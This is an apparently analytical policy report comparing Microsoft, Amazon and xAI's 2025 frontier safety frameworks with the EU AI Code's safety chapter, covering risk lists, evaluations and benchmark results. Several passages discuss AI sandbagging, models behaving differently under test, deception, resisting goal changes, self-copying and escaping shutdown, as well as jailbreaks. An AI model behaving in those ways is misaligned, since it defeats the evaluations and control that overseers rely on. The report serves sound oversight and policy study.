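# How the 2025 safety frameworks of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and smaller developers compare with the EU Code's safety and security chapter

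## The Seoul frameworks, the EU Code and the test for a gap

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by May 2024. That month, around the AI Seoul Summit, a larger group of companies promised to do the same.

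In July 2025 the European Union published its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which provides a standard for assessing these frameworks. Its Safety and Security Chapter contains ten commitments that developers can use to show they meet the EU's rules for the most powerful models. From here on, "the Code" means this chapter unless otherwise stated. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have all signed it, and each already had a framework, or at least a draft, when it came out. How much of the Code they had already promised to do, and how much required something new, depends partly on how much weight one gives a corporate promise.

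### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen organisations initially agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Others joined later, and the UK government added their names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

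The companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed that these frameworks would centre on thresholds. Each company decides in advance when a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced. It explains how it chose this threshold and gives examples of situations that would cross it. It then assesses its models before deployment (and, "as appropriate", before and during training) to see whether any has crossed the threshold or is close to it. The company also says which safeguards would bring the risk back below the threshold, including how it would protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. If no safeguard is good enough, the company does not develop or deploy the model.

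In the remaining paragraphs, on accountability and openness, companies commit to assigning roles and resources to this work, publishing how they are carrying it out, and explaining what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics play. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, but they should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

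This let companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards around the model or by the setting in which people use it, as long as one could tell whether the model had crossed them. The text names no body to check the frameworks and sets no penalty for a bad one. Unsurprisingly, the resulting frameworks are very different from one another.

### The three main documents

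Version 1 of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) is fourteen pages long. Microsoft says the framework stems from a pledge it made with fifteen other companies in May 2024, and that its purpose is to manage potential risks to national security and large-scale risks to public safety. The company screens its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous capabilities, assesses more closely any model that shows them, and scales its safeguards to what it finds. Microsoft's general AI governance programme, which covers all its models, handles other risks.

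Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also dates from February 2025 and cites Seoul. The framework itself takes up five of the document's eight pages, and an appendix on the company's existing security practices fills the other three. Amazon describes the core of the framework as a commitment not to deploy its own frontier models if they "exceed specified risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards in place". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave Amazon feedback during drafting.

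xAI put out a draft in February 2025 and its final *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. In those nine pages xAI (2025) deals with two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and describes the tests, numerical limits and safeguards it applies to models such as Grok. It mentions neither the Seoul commitments nor the Code.

Microsoft and Amazon published five months before the final Code existed, so they can't be blamed for not following it. They could have seen drafts, though, because independent experts spent nine months writing the Code and took comments from providers. By the time xAI published on 20 August, the Code was six weeks old and the company had already announced that it would sign, so timing is a weaker excuse for gaps in its framework. xAI writes of "risk acceptance criteria", and the Code's term is "systemic risk acceptance criteria". xAI may have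 borrowed the phrase, or it may just be ordinary risk-management language.

### Where the Code stands in law

The Code is based on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may arise because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

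The duties themselves are in Article 55, which a non-profit reproduces on its AI Act website as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. There are four:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the EU;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers;
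- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Whether a model falls under these rules depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, based on its capabilities or impact. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, after the amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*.

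Microsoft's framework also has a compute trigger, but at 10^26 FLOP it is ten times higher than the EU's, and it counts only pre-training. A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would therefore fall under the EU's presumption without reaching Microsoft's automatic trigger, though Microsoft also screens any model that it is optimising for frontier capabilities or otherwise expects to have them. Amazon and xAI give no compute figure.

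The experts who chaired the drafting also had doubts about the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but their concern was that it could cover too many models. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. Their examples of models in scope were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from the three leading laboratories. The Code is demanding because they wrote it with such companies in mind, which may explain some apparent shortfalls at other companies.

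Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. A provider that follows neither has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a signatory that did everything in the Code could, in principle, still be in breach of the Act.

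Signing the Code mostly gives a company an easier relationship with the regulator. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says that, for companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission will focus on whether they are doing what the Code asks. Other companies should expect more requests for information and for access to their models, and must explain how their own measures satisfy the law, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the Code. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

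The duties began on 2 August 2025, as set out in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The powers to enforce them, which include demanding information and recalling models, followed on 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In its FAQ, the Commission accepts that signatories may need time, particularly for cybersecurity, and says it will treat those that have not yet put everything in place as acting in good faith. A gap in a 2025 framework therefore shows that work remains, but it is not by itself evidence that the developer broke a rule.

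### The ten Commitments

Each Commitment in the Code has numbered Measures, which are the practical steps for carrying it out. Most of the detailed comparison is at the level of these Measures. The names in this table follow the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

| No. | Commitment | What a signatory undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a state-of-the-art framework, and notify the AI Office of it |
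| 2 | Systemic risk identification | Find the model's systemic risks by a structured process and develop scenarios for each |
| 3 | Systemic risk analysis | Study each risk through outside information, model tests, risk modelling, estimates and monitoring after release |
| 4 | Systemic risk acceptance determination | Set criteria for acceptable risk and decide by them whether to go ahead |
| 5 | Safety mitigations | Put appropriate safeguards in place throughout the model's life |
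| 6 | Security mitigations | Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
| 7 | Safety and Security Model Reports | Report to the AI Office on the model and its risks before placing it on the market, and keep the report current |
| 8 | Systemic risk responsibility allocation | Assign responsibilities and resources, and promote a healthy risk culture |
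| 9 | Serious incident reporting | Track and document serious incidents and report them to the authorities |
| 10 | Additional documentation | Keep records of all this and publish summaries where necessary |

The Seoul text and the EU Code both cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, security and internal roles. Commitments 7 and 9 of the Code go beyond the Seoul text. The Seoul companies promised to share further detail with governments "as appropriate", but none of them agreed to send a regulator a report on each new model before release, or to notify anyone of a serious incident. The 2025 frameworks are likely to be thinnest in these two areas, because nobody had asked for such reports or notifications when the companies agreed to write the frameworks.

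### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cohere, IBM and Mistral AI. xAI appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, which the Code's other two chapters cover.

Of the sixteen companies that first agreed to the Seoul commitments, eight signed the whole Code and xAI signed one chapter. The other seven are not on the list of signatories: G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. NVIDIA and Magic, which also have frameworks, are not on it either. The Commission notes that some signatures take a while to appear.

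The Commission lets a provider sign the Safety and Security Chapter even if it has no model with systemic risk and no plan to build one. Cohere's signature, for example, does not show that Cohere owes the duties in Article 55. A company that has not signed still owes those duties if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

### How to tell whether there is a gap

The gap analysis that the Commission suggests to non-signatories works just as well on signatories' frameworks. It compares a Measure from the Code with the relevant passages of a company's framework. The Measure is "met on paper" if the framework commits the company to everything the Measure requires, "partly met" if it commits the company to only part of that, and "not met" if it commits the company to none of it. These verdicts apply to the 2025 texts, so a 2026 revision can show that a company later closed a gap,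 but it does not change the verdict on the earlier text.

The comparison is "on paper" because a framework is a public promise, which is weak evidence of what a company does. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its thresholds without safeguards, but only its launch history could show whether it has kept to that. A company may also do something regularly without mentioning it in its framework, or may put it in another document, as Microsoft does with the risks it leaves to its general governance programme. Under the Code, the public will see less than the regulator, because signatories give the AI Office their framework unredacted and publish only summaries where necessary. "Not met" therefore means only that the company had not made a public commitment.

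The verdicts also involve some judgement, because the Measures often use words like "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", and two careful readers could disagree about whether a given paragraph is enough. Samwald and colleagues also allow that a provider may reach an equal or better result by other, more efficient means, so a framework can be sensible even if it does not meet the exact wording of a Measure.

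The verbs are easier to judge, and they often show whether a company has made a commitment, especially in xAI's framework. In a passage on transparency, xAI lists kinds of information that it "may publish", including benchmark results and reviews of whether it is following its own framework. In the middle of that list, it promises that "we will allow xAI employees to anonymously report concerns about nonadherence", with protection from retaliation. An employee who found no such channel could fairly say that xAI had broken its word. xAI could withhold the benchmark results without breaking its word, because it said only that it "may" publish them.

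A statement counts towards a verdict if it says "will", as the Code's own Measures do ("Signatories will"), but not if it says "may". A plain present tense also counts. When Amazon writes that it conducts evaluations "on an ongoing basis", it is telling the public how it works, and readers can hold it to that. Where a document hedges in general but makes a specific commitment, the specific commitment counts. For example, xAI introduces its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", but some pages later it gives specific limits for deployment without a "may". Counting those limits is a little generous to xAI, but a stricter reading would discount most of the document because of one verb in its introduction.

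## Which risks the developers identified

Developers test for, set limits on and report only the risks they list at the start. Commitment 2 of the Code is about drawing up that list. Microsoft and Amazon each list three risks, and xAI lists two broad ones. All three companies cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. None covers manipulation, and their treatment of loss of control is patchy.

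### How a signatory finds its risks

Commitment 2 applies to each model separately, and it combines an open search with a fixed list.

The signatory starts from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and lists those its model could pose that might be systemic. It has to draw on examples from Samwald and colleagues, which extend well beyond weapons to major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, economic security, concentration of power and non-human welfare. It also considers serious incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and the EU's panel of independent scientific experts.

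It then examines the nature of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, drawn from the Act's definition of systemic risk. The first is that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Six further characteristics add weight, such as whether the harm could develop faster than safeguards can respond, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause it.

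The signatory also considers where the risk would come from. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (a model's tendencies, such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals) and 13 affordances and circumstances, such as the tools a model can use or how easily someone could remove its safeguards. On this basis, the signatory decides which candidate risks are systemic.

A signatory has to consider sexual images of real people made without their consent, which are among the examples in Appendix 1.1. Because much weaker models can also make such images, the signatory might conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities and drop it, but it would have to record that decision.

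Four specified risks bypass this filter, and every signatory has to include them:

- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation: strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

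Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios describing how each identified risk might come about. They need only be "appropriate" in number and detail, but later duties depend on them. For example, a signatory's testers have to draw at least as much capability out of a model as the attackers in its scenarios could. A signatory also can't treat a new model as no riskier than an old one if it foresees a materially different scenario.

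The table sets the three 2025 frameworks against the specified risks. It covers only whether the company identified the risk.

| Specified risk | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Met on paper for attacks; accidents missing | Met on paper for attacks; accidents missing | Met on paper for attacks; accidents missing |
| Cyber offence | Met on paper | Met on paper | Met on paper |
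| Loss of control | Partly met, through "advanced autonomy" | Partly met, through "automated AI R&D" | Met on paper |
| Harmful manipulation | Not met | Not met | Not met |

### Weapons and cyberattacks

Microsoft tracks whether a model could give "significant capability uplift" to someone trying to develop and deploy a CBRN weapon or carry out a highly destructive cyberattack. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Amazon tracks nearly the same two risks, and counts only help beyond what published research and existing tools such as internet search provide.

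xAI puts both under malicious use and concentrates on events that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It considers radiological and nuclear weapons but concludes that its models pose an acceptable risk there. It is reasonably confident that their training included no secret nuclear information, and it thinks that strict controls on nuclear material would stop anyone from acting on what the models do know. One may or may not find this convincing, but the approach is much like the Code's: xAI names the risk, examines it and explains why it is tolerable.

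All three companies' frameworks discuss people who intend harm. None directly addresses a legitimate laboratory that releases a pathogen after following a model's bad advice, though the Code's definition would cover that case. This gap is small compared with those discussed below.

### Is autonomy the same as loss of control?

The third capability on Microsoft's list is "advanced autonomy", a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research. This overlaps with the Code's definition of loss of control, because Samwald and colleagues describe a model autonomously creating or improving other AI models as one route to losing control.

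Their definition also includes propensities, though. People might lose control of a model because it deceives them, seeks power or resists changes to its goals. Microsoft's scale for autonomy runs from coding tasks that take a human less than an hour to full automation of AI research, so it measures only how much a model can do unaided. A model at the top of the scale could still stop whenever told to, and the score wouldn't show whether a much less capable model hid its mistakes from its overseers.

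Microsoft's focus on autonomy is defensible because a model that can't carry out long tasks alone probably can't escape its developer either, which makes autonomy a useful early warning. xAI similarly argues that many loss-of-control scenarios assume a model that can secretly copy itself across servers or prevent its own shutdown, and that it already tracks the necessary hacking skills as a misuse risk. The case for relying on autonomy weakens as models improve, because once every new model is highly autonomous, measuring autonomy no longer helps a developer tell which models are likely to misbehave. Microsoft's 2026 revision lists loss of control separately and keeps advanced autonomy beside it, which suggests that the company no longer thinks one covers the other, if it ever did.

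Amazon is further from the Code. Its third entry, "automated AI R&D", concerns a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Amazon warns that this could speed up the arrival of models that pose greater CBRN, cyber "or other severe risks". It also defines its critical capabilities as ones that could cause significant harm "if misused", which assumes a human wrongdoer in every case. A test for automated research might still catch a model that was becoming hard to control, but Amazon does not discuss a model acting against the wishes of the people running it.

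xAI is the only one of the three to name loss of control, and the only one to look at propensities as well as capabilities. xAI sorts model behaviours into abuse potential (such as vulnerability to attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. These correspond fairly well to the Code's affordances, propensities and capabilities. It also connects behaviours to risks, as the Code requires. Better hacking skills, for instance, raise the risk of a rogue AI but do little to change the risk of bioterrorism. On the sources of risk, then, xAI's nine pages are closer to the Code than Microsoft's fourteen.

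### The missing risk: manipulation

None of the three frameworks lists harmful manipulation or sets a threshold for it. xAI's comes nearest, because the propensities it measures are deception and sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear). xAI also instructs its models "to not deceive or deliberately mislead the user".

xAI measures honesty because it bears on loss of control, and its test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The test does not measure whether the model could change what large numbers of people believe, and a model could pass it while persuading people with carefully selected true statements. Honesty probably does make a model somewhat less useful to a propagandist, since deception is one of the means of manipulation in the Code's definition.

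xAI's instruction protects the user of the model, but in many cases of manipulation the user is the manipulator, and the victims are voters or officials who may not know that a machine wrote what they are reading. xAI's section on malicious use could have covered these cases, but it is about violence, weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Sycophancy is even further from the Code's definition of manipulation. Flattery could do real damage across millions of conversations, but it doesn't fit the definition because a model that agrees with everyone isn't pursuing a strategy to steer them toward a particular belief or action. xAI has some measurements that would be useful in assessing manipulation, but it never identifies manipulation as a risk.

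### Scenarios: five steps for one risk and none for another

The fullest scenario in the three documents is xAI's account of biological and chemical weapons. xAI starts from how an attacker would design a bioweapon: think of a plan, obtain a blueprint, build the agent, test it, learn from the results and try again. It then picks out five critical steps at which its models should refuse detailed information or substantial help:

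- planning, or coming up with ideas for a pathogen or chemical weapon;
- circumvention, or getting round controls on restricted supplies and equipment;
- materials, or acquiring or producing listed pathogens and chemicals;
- theory, or understanding what makes a pathogen more transmissible or virulent;
- methods, or carrying out the relevant laboratory work.

xAI worked these out with SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit), the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation RAND and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Each step is a bottleneck, so a model that refuses to help there can hold up the whole attempt, and xAI aims filters at exactly these topics. This is what a scenario is for. It turns a vague fear into a list of places to intervene.

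xAI leaves out who the attacker is. Microsoft and Amazon do the opposite. Microsoft distinguishes an expert with a PhD from someone with a general science education, and Amazon describes a non-expert whom a model guides to a working weapon, but neither explains the route from the first question to the finished weapon. Since the Code leaves the level of detail open, a lenient reader could accept Amazon's single sentence as a scenario. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI meets Measure 2.2 on paper and the other two partly meet it.

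xAI has no such list for cyberattacks, though it is working on one. For loss of control it offers a reason for not having one: the company calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". They are certainly harder to specify than a bioweapon, which has a known production process. But Measure 2.2 requires scenarios for every identified risk, and xAI manages to sketch one in the same paragraph, in which a superintelligent system escapes its developers with the help of hacking skills. It could have gone through that story as it went through the bioweapon, asking what the model would need at each stage and where someone could stop it. For loss of control, xAI does not meet Measure 2.2.

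### Short lists and open searches

Microsoft comes closest to the Code's open search for risks. It drew on advice from internal and external experts, continues to study the severity and likelihood of other potential risks, adds the highest-priority ones to its framework, and promises to revisit its list "frequently". This partly meets Measure 2.1, but Microsoft does not explain where it looks for new risks or what makes one a priority. It also keeps a single list for all its frontier models, whereas the Code requires developers to identify risks anew for each model. Microsoft's wider governance programme deals with other risks, such as bias, but Microsoft does not say whether anyone in that programme checks if these risks are systemic under the Act.

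Amazon starts from the three risk domains in its framework. It promises to review the framework at least once a year and to work with governments and experts so that its thresholds account for "potentially new" threats, but it describes no procedure for finding them. In practice, Amazon also seems to work from the three domains. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it states that it defines and classifies the risks of its Nova models through its own framework and thresholds. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues tested the company's most capable model for risks in the same three domains.

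xAI watches how the public uses Grok on the social network X and credits this with speeding up its identification of risks. The Code also treats information from models in use as an input, but xAI describes no step that would turn an observation into a new entry on its list. One section of its framework has the title "Operational and Societal Risks", yet the text under it is mostly about transparency, outside review and information security, and it doesn't name a single societal risk to look for. Amazon and xAI partly meet the open half of Measure 2.1 at best.

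The same weakness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave most providers scores near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories. Writing such a commitment does not seem to be the main difficulty, since METR (2025) published an example framework that uses the Code's terms, covers all four specified risks and includes a structured process for identifying the systemic risks relevant to each model.

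The companies had reasons for keeping their lists short. Microsoft wanted to concentrate on capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term and leave more speculative ones to research. It also argued that many other risks depend heavily on how and where people use a model, and on laws and norms that differ between regions. Amazon limited its framework to severe risks that are unique to frontier models and need specialised tests and safeguards, and it manages the rest under eight "dimensions" of responsible AI. This reasoning has some merit, because a company that put forty risks through its deepest testing might not test any of them well.

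The Code's list is wide because the Act's definition of systemic risk is wide, and the European Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Samwald and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle. They argue that where the science is too poor for a complete assessment, signatories should consider how quickly people are adopting models and how quickly the models are improving. On this view, the fact that a risk is speculative is a reason to keep examining it.

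The two positions are closer than they look, because the Code requires a wide search for risks but then applies a narrow test to the risks found. Amazon's "unique to frontier AI models" is almost the same test as the Code's first essential characteristic. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the Code's chairs ask the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A signatory could search as widely as the Code requires and still finish with a list not much longer than Microsoft's. It would, however, have to do that search for each model and give reasons for the risks it dropped.

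That argument can't justify leaving out manipulation, or Microsoft's and Amazon's thin treatment of loss of control. Both are specified risks under the Code, so signatories can't exclude them.

### What the 2026 revisions added

In February 2026 Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities, with definitions close to the Code's. Neither has risk levels yet, and Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for these capabilities and what level of risk to accept. It also added much of the missing process for identifying and analyzing risks. It now looks for new risks through open-ended attempts to make models misbehave, horizon scanning, literature reviews, incident monitoring and conversations with outside experts, and it models scenarios, attackers and bottlenecks for each tracked capability. In the change log, Microsoft cites the Code alongside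 new laws in New York and California, so the Code was not the only reason for the changes.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, goes further in adopting the Code's language. It names all four specified risks, cites the Code for the terms, and sets out a process that follows Measure 2.1 almost step by step. Its view of cyber risk has also changed. In 2025 xAI reported that its models remained below the offensive abilities of a human professional, whereas the company now writes that frontier models can already give attackers meaningful help.

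The new text is less specific in places, however. It has a separate subsection on how xAI addresses each of CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but none on manipulation. It keeps the remark about speculative loss-of-control scenarios. xAI states that it has developed scenarios for the most significant risks but does not publish them, and the text no longer lists the five critical steps for biological and chemical weapons. xAI still promises to identify "critical steps" and may well use the same ones internally, but outsiders can no longer check which steps it uses.

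## How models were tested and risks estimated

After listing its risks, a developer has to find out how much each new model adds to them. Commitment 3 of the Code covers this work, from gathering outside information to estimating the harm. By 2025 Microsoft and Amazon had promised most of the testing the Code requires. Estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm are much harder to find in the xAI, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks.

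### Which models get tested

Under the Code, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment of every model with systemic risk before placing it on the market. It also runs simpler tests at chosen points during development. Samwald and colleagues call these tests "lighter-touch" evaluations and exempt them from the Code's detailed standards, because the model will undergo the full assessment anyway.

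Microsoft screens models with a light test, its "leading indicator assessment", and only those that do well enough go on to deeper testing. The screen applies to models that meet the 10^26 FLOP trigger or that Microsoft considers aimed at the frontier or likely to reach it.

Suppose Microsoft builds the model from the earlier example, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, to be fast and cheap. The Code would require a full assessment. Microsoft's 2025 framework would not require any screening, because the model falls below its compute trigger and nobody at the company expects it to be at the frontier. The model would go through only the general AI governance programme, which might not include tests of whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

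Microsoft counts only pre-training compute, which makes the gap a little wider. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) would not reach the trigger, even though its total is 1.2 × 10^26.

Microsoft reasonably calls the link between compute and performance "imperfect", and its frontier trigger can cover a small model that the company expects to perform unusually well. But the trigger depends on those expectations, which Microsoft forms before the tests that would check them.

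A footnote in the framework may contain a bigger gap. Microsoft defines frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general skill, or performance beyond the frontier in most. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A model that only equalled its best rivals could therefore fall under the Act but go through Microsoft's screen without triggering the deeper assessment.

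The Code allows less advanced methods where they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. Microsoft's screen can't do that by itself, because it shows only that a model is no better than its rivals, and the rivals may be dangerous. Microsoft could argue that such a model adds little risk, since people can already use the rivals. This is a decent argument if the rivals are free to download, but a weak one if their developers keep them behind strong safeguards.

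Amazon promises to put every frontier model it develops through its full set of evaluations before deployment, and to test deployed models again before any major update that could meaningfully improve their capabilities. But it does not define "frontier model", so outsiders can't tell which models qualify. xAI applies its framework to "AI models such as Grok" and does not say what would trigger an evaluation or when evaluations would take place, though it promises to reassess cyber risks in future releases.

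### What the Code expects of a test

Measure 3.1 requires a signatory to gather information not tied to a particular model, for example from scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts or interviews with experts. This information shapes the tests under Measure 3.2, which must be at least "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define that as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The tests must include some open-ended exploration, since a fixed list of questions can't reveal behaviour that nobody thought to ask about.

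Appendix 3 contains the detailed standards. Results need internal validity, meaning they are accurate within the test itself. This requires, for instance, a large enough sample and test questions that were not in the training data. Results also need external validity, meaning they are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Other researchers should be able to reproduce them.

Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. A model may score badly because the tester wrote poor prompts or gave it no tools, or because it is "sandbagging" (hiding its abilities during a test). Signatories must minimise both problems. Their testers must at least match the attackers in their risk scenarios, so they should try fine-tuning the model if those attackers could. They must also test the model with the kinds of tools and software that real users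 will connect to it.

The signatory then tests its safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. The more the signatory relies on its safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be. For example, a company that admits its model could help a bioterrorist, but relies on a filter to prevent this, must test that filter very thoroughly.

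Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, testers should have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Suggested qualifications include a PhD or three years of relevant work. Testers also need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough computing power and engineering help to find bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. For most tests, at least 20 business days is appropriate under the Code.

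### Three ways of testing

Microsoft's screen covers six general skills, such as scientific reasoning, long-term planning with tools, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these skills as precursors of dangerous capabilities. It uses only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on which the best models typically score below 70%, because easier benchmarks don't separate strong models from very strong ones. The company runs the screen during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months.

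General benchmarks indicate dangerous capabilities only indirectly. A model trained heavily on biology papers might be average at reasoning but still know a lot about pathogens. Microsoft describes general benchmarks as the most useful indicator currently available, and intends to move towards testing for dangerous capabilities directly.

The deeper assessment does test for them directly, using adversarial testing and "state-of-the-art methods". Each evaluation includes a statement on how robust the method is and any doubts about its validity. To elicit the model's full abilities, Microsoft fine-tunes it, improves the prompts, connects it to tools or has several copies work together. The effort "should be extrapolated out" to the resources of the attackers in Microsoft's threat models. The Code set nearly the same standard five months later. Microsoft does not mention sandbagging, though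 fine-tuning may help against it. Microsoft repeats the deeper assessment at least every six months.

Amazon first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the outer limits of what a model can do, then a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the protections are adequate. The distinction is useful because a model that refuses to help with a weapon looks the same from outside as one that doesn't know how. Amazon uses benchmarks, red teaming (in which experts attack the model) and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. It accepts that one test will rarely be enough, but does not explain how it reaches the "outer bounds" of a model's abilities or how its testers' efforts compare with an attacker's.

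xAI relies mainly on public benchmarks, and names them:

- the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on practical laboratory work with viruses;
- the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity;
- BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail;
- Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges;
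- MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, which xAI "may use" along with a test of sycophancy.

xAI also has an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, developed with SecureBio, and refers to independent tests of its models' hacking skills. Naming the benchmarks helps outsiders, who can run many of them on Grok themselves. However, public questions can leak into training data, and xAI does not promise the fine-tuning or tool-building that would show what a determined attacker could get. xAI warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The company is working on more natural test environments, which may help, but its framework includes no method for handling this in the meantime.

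The table applies the report's three verdicts to the testing part of the Code.

| What the Code requires | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information (Measure 3.1) | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| State-of-the-art evaluations (Measure 3.2) | Met on paper for models that get the deeper assessment; open-ended testing missing | Met on paper for its three risks; open-ended testing unclear | Partly met, mostly through benchmarks |
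| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | Met on paper for matching attackers; sandbagging missing | Partly met | Not met |
| Safeguards under attack (Appendix 3.3) | Partly met | Met on paper | Partly met, for misuse |
| Qualified teams with time and access (Appendix 3.4) | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |

xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all consult experts and consider what people can already do without the model, but none promises to search regularly for outside information on each risk. Amazon promises to check whether malicious actors can still reliably draw out a dangerous capability once safeguards are in place. xAI continually tests its models' resistance to jailbreaks. Microsoft evaluates a model again after adding safeguards, but doesn't say that it will attack them. Microsoft and Amazon both mention qualified specialists on their testing teams. None of the three companies commits to a minimum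 testing period.

### Amazon's tests of Nova Premier

In July 2025, Krishna and colleagues published an evaluation of Nova Premier that shows Amazon's framework in use. They compared the model with an older one, Nova Pro, and concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release.

The table also contains later results for the same two models on VCT and Cybench, from *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026).

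| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA (correcting a laboratory procedure) | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-bench | 10% | 23% |
| VCT (2026 paper) | 15% | 30% |
| Cybench, with guidance (2026 paper) | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Simulations in which judges flagged some behaviour | 33% | 56% |

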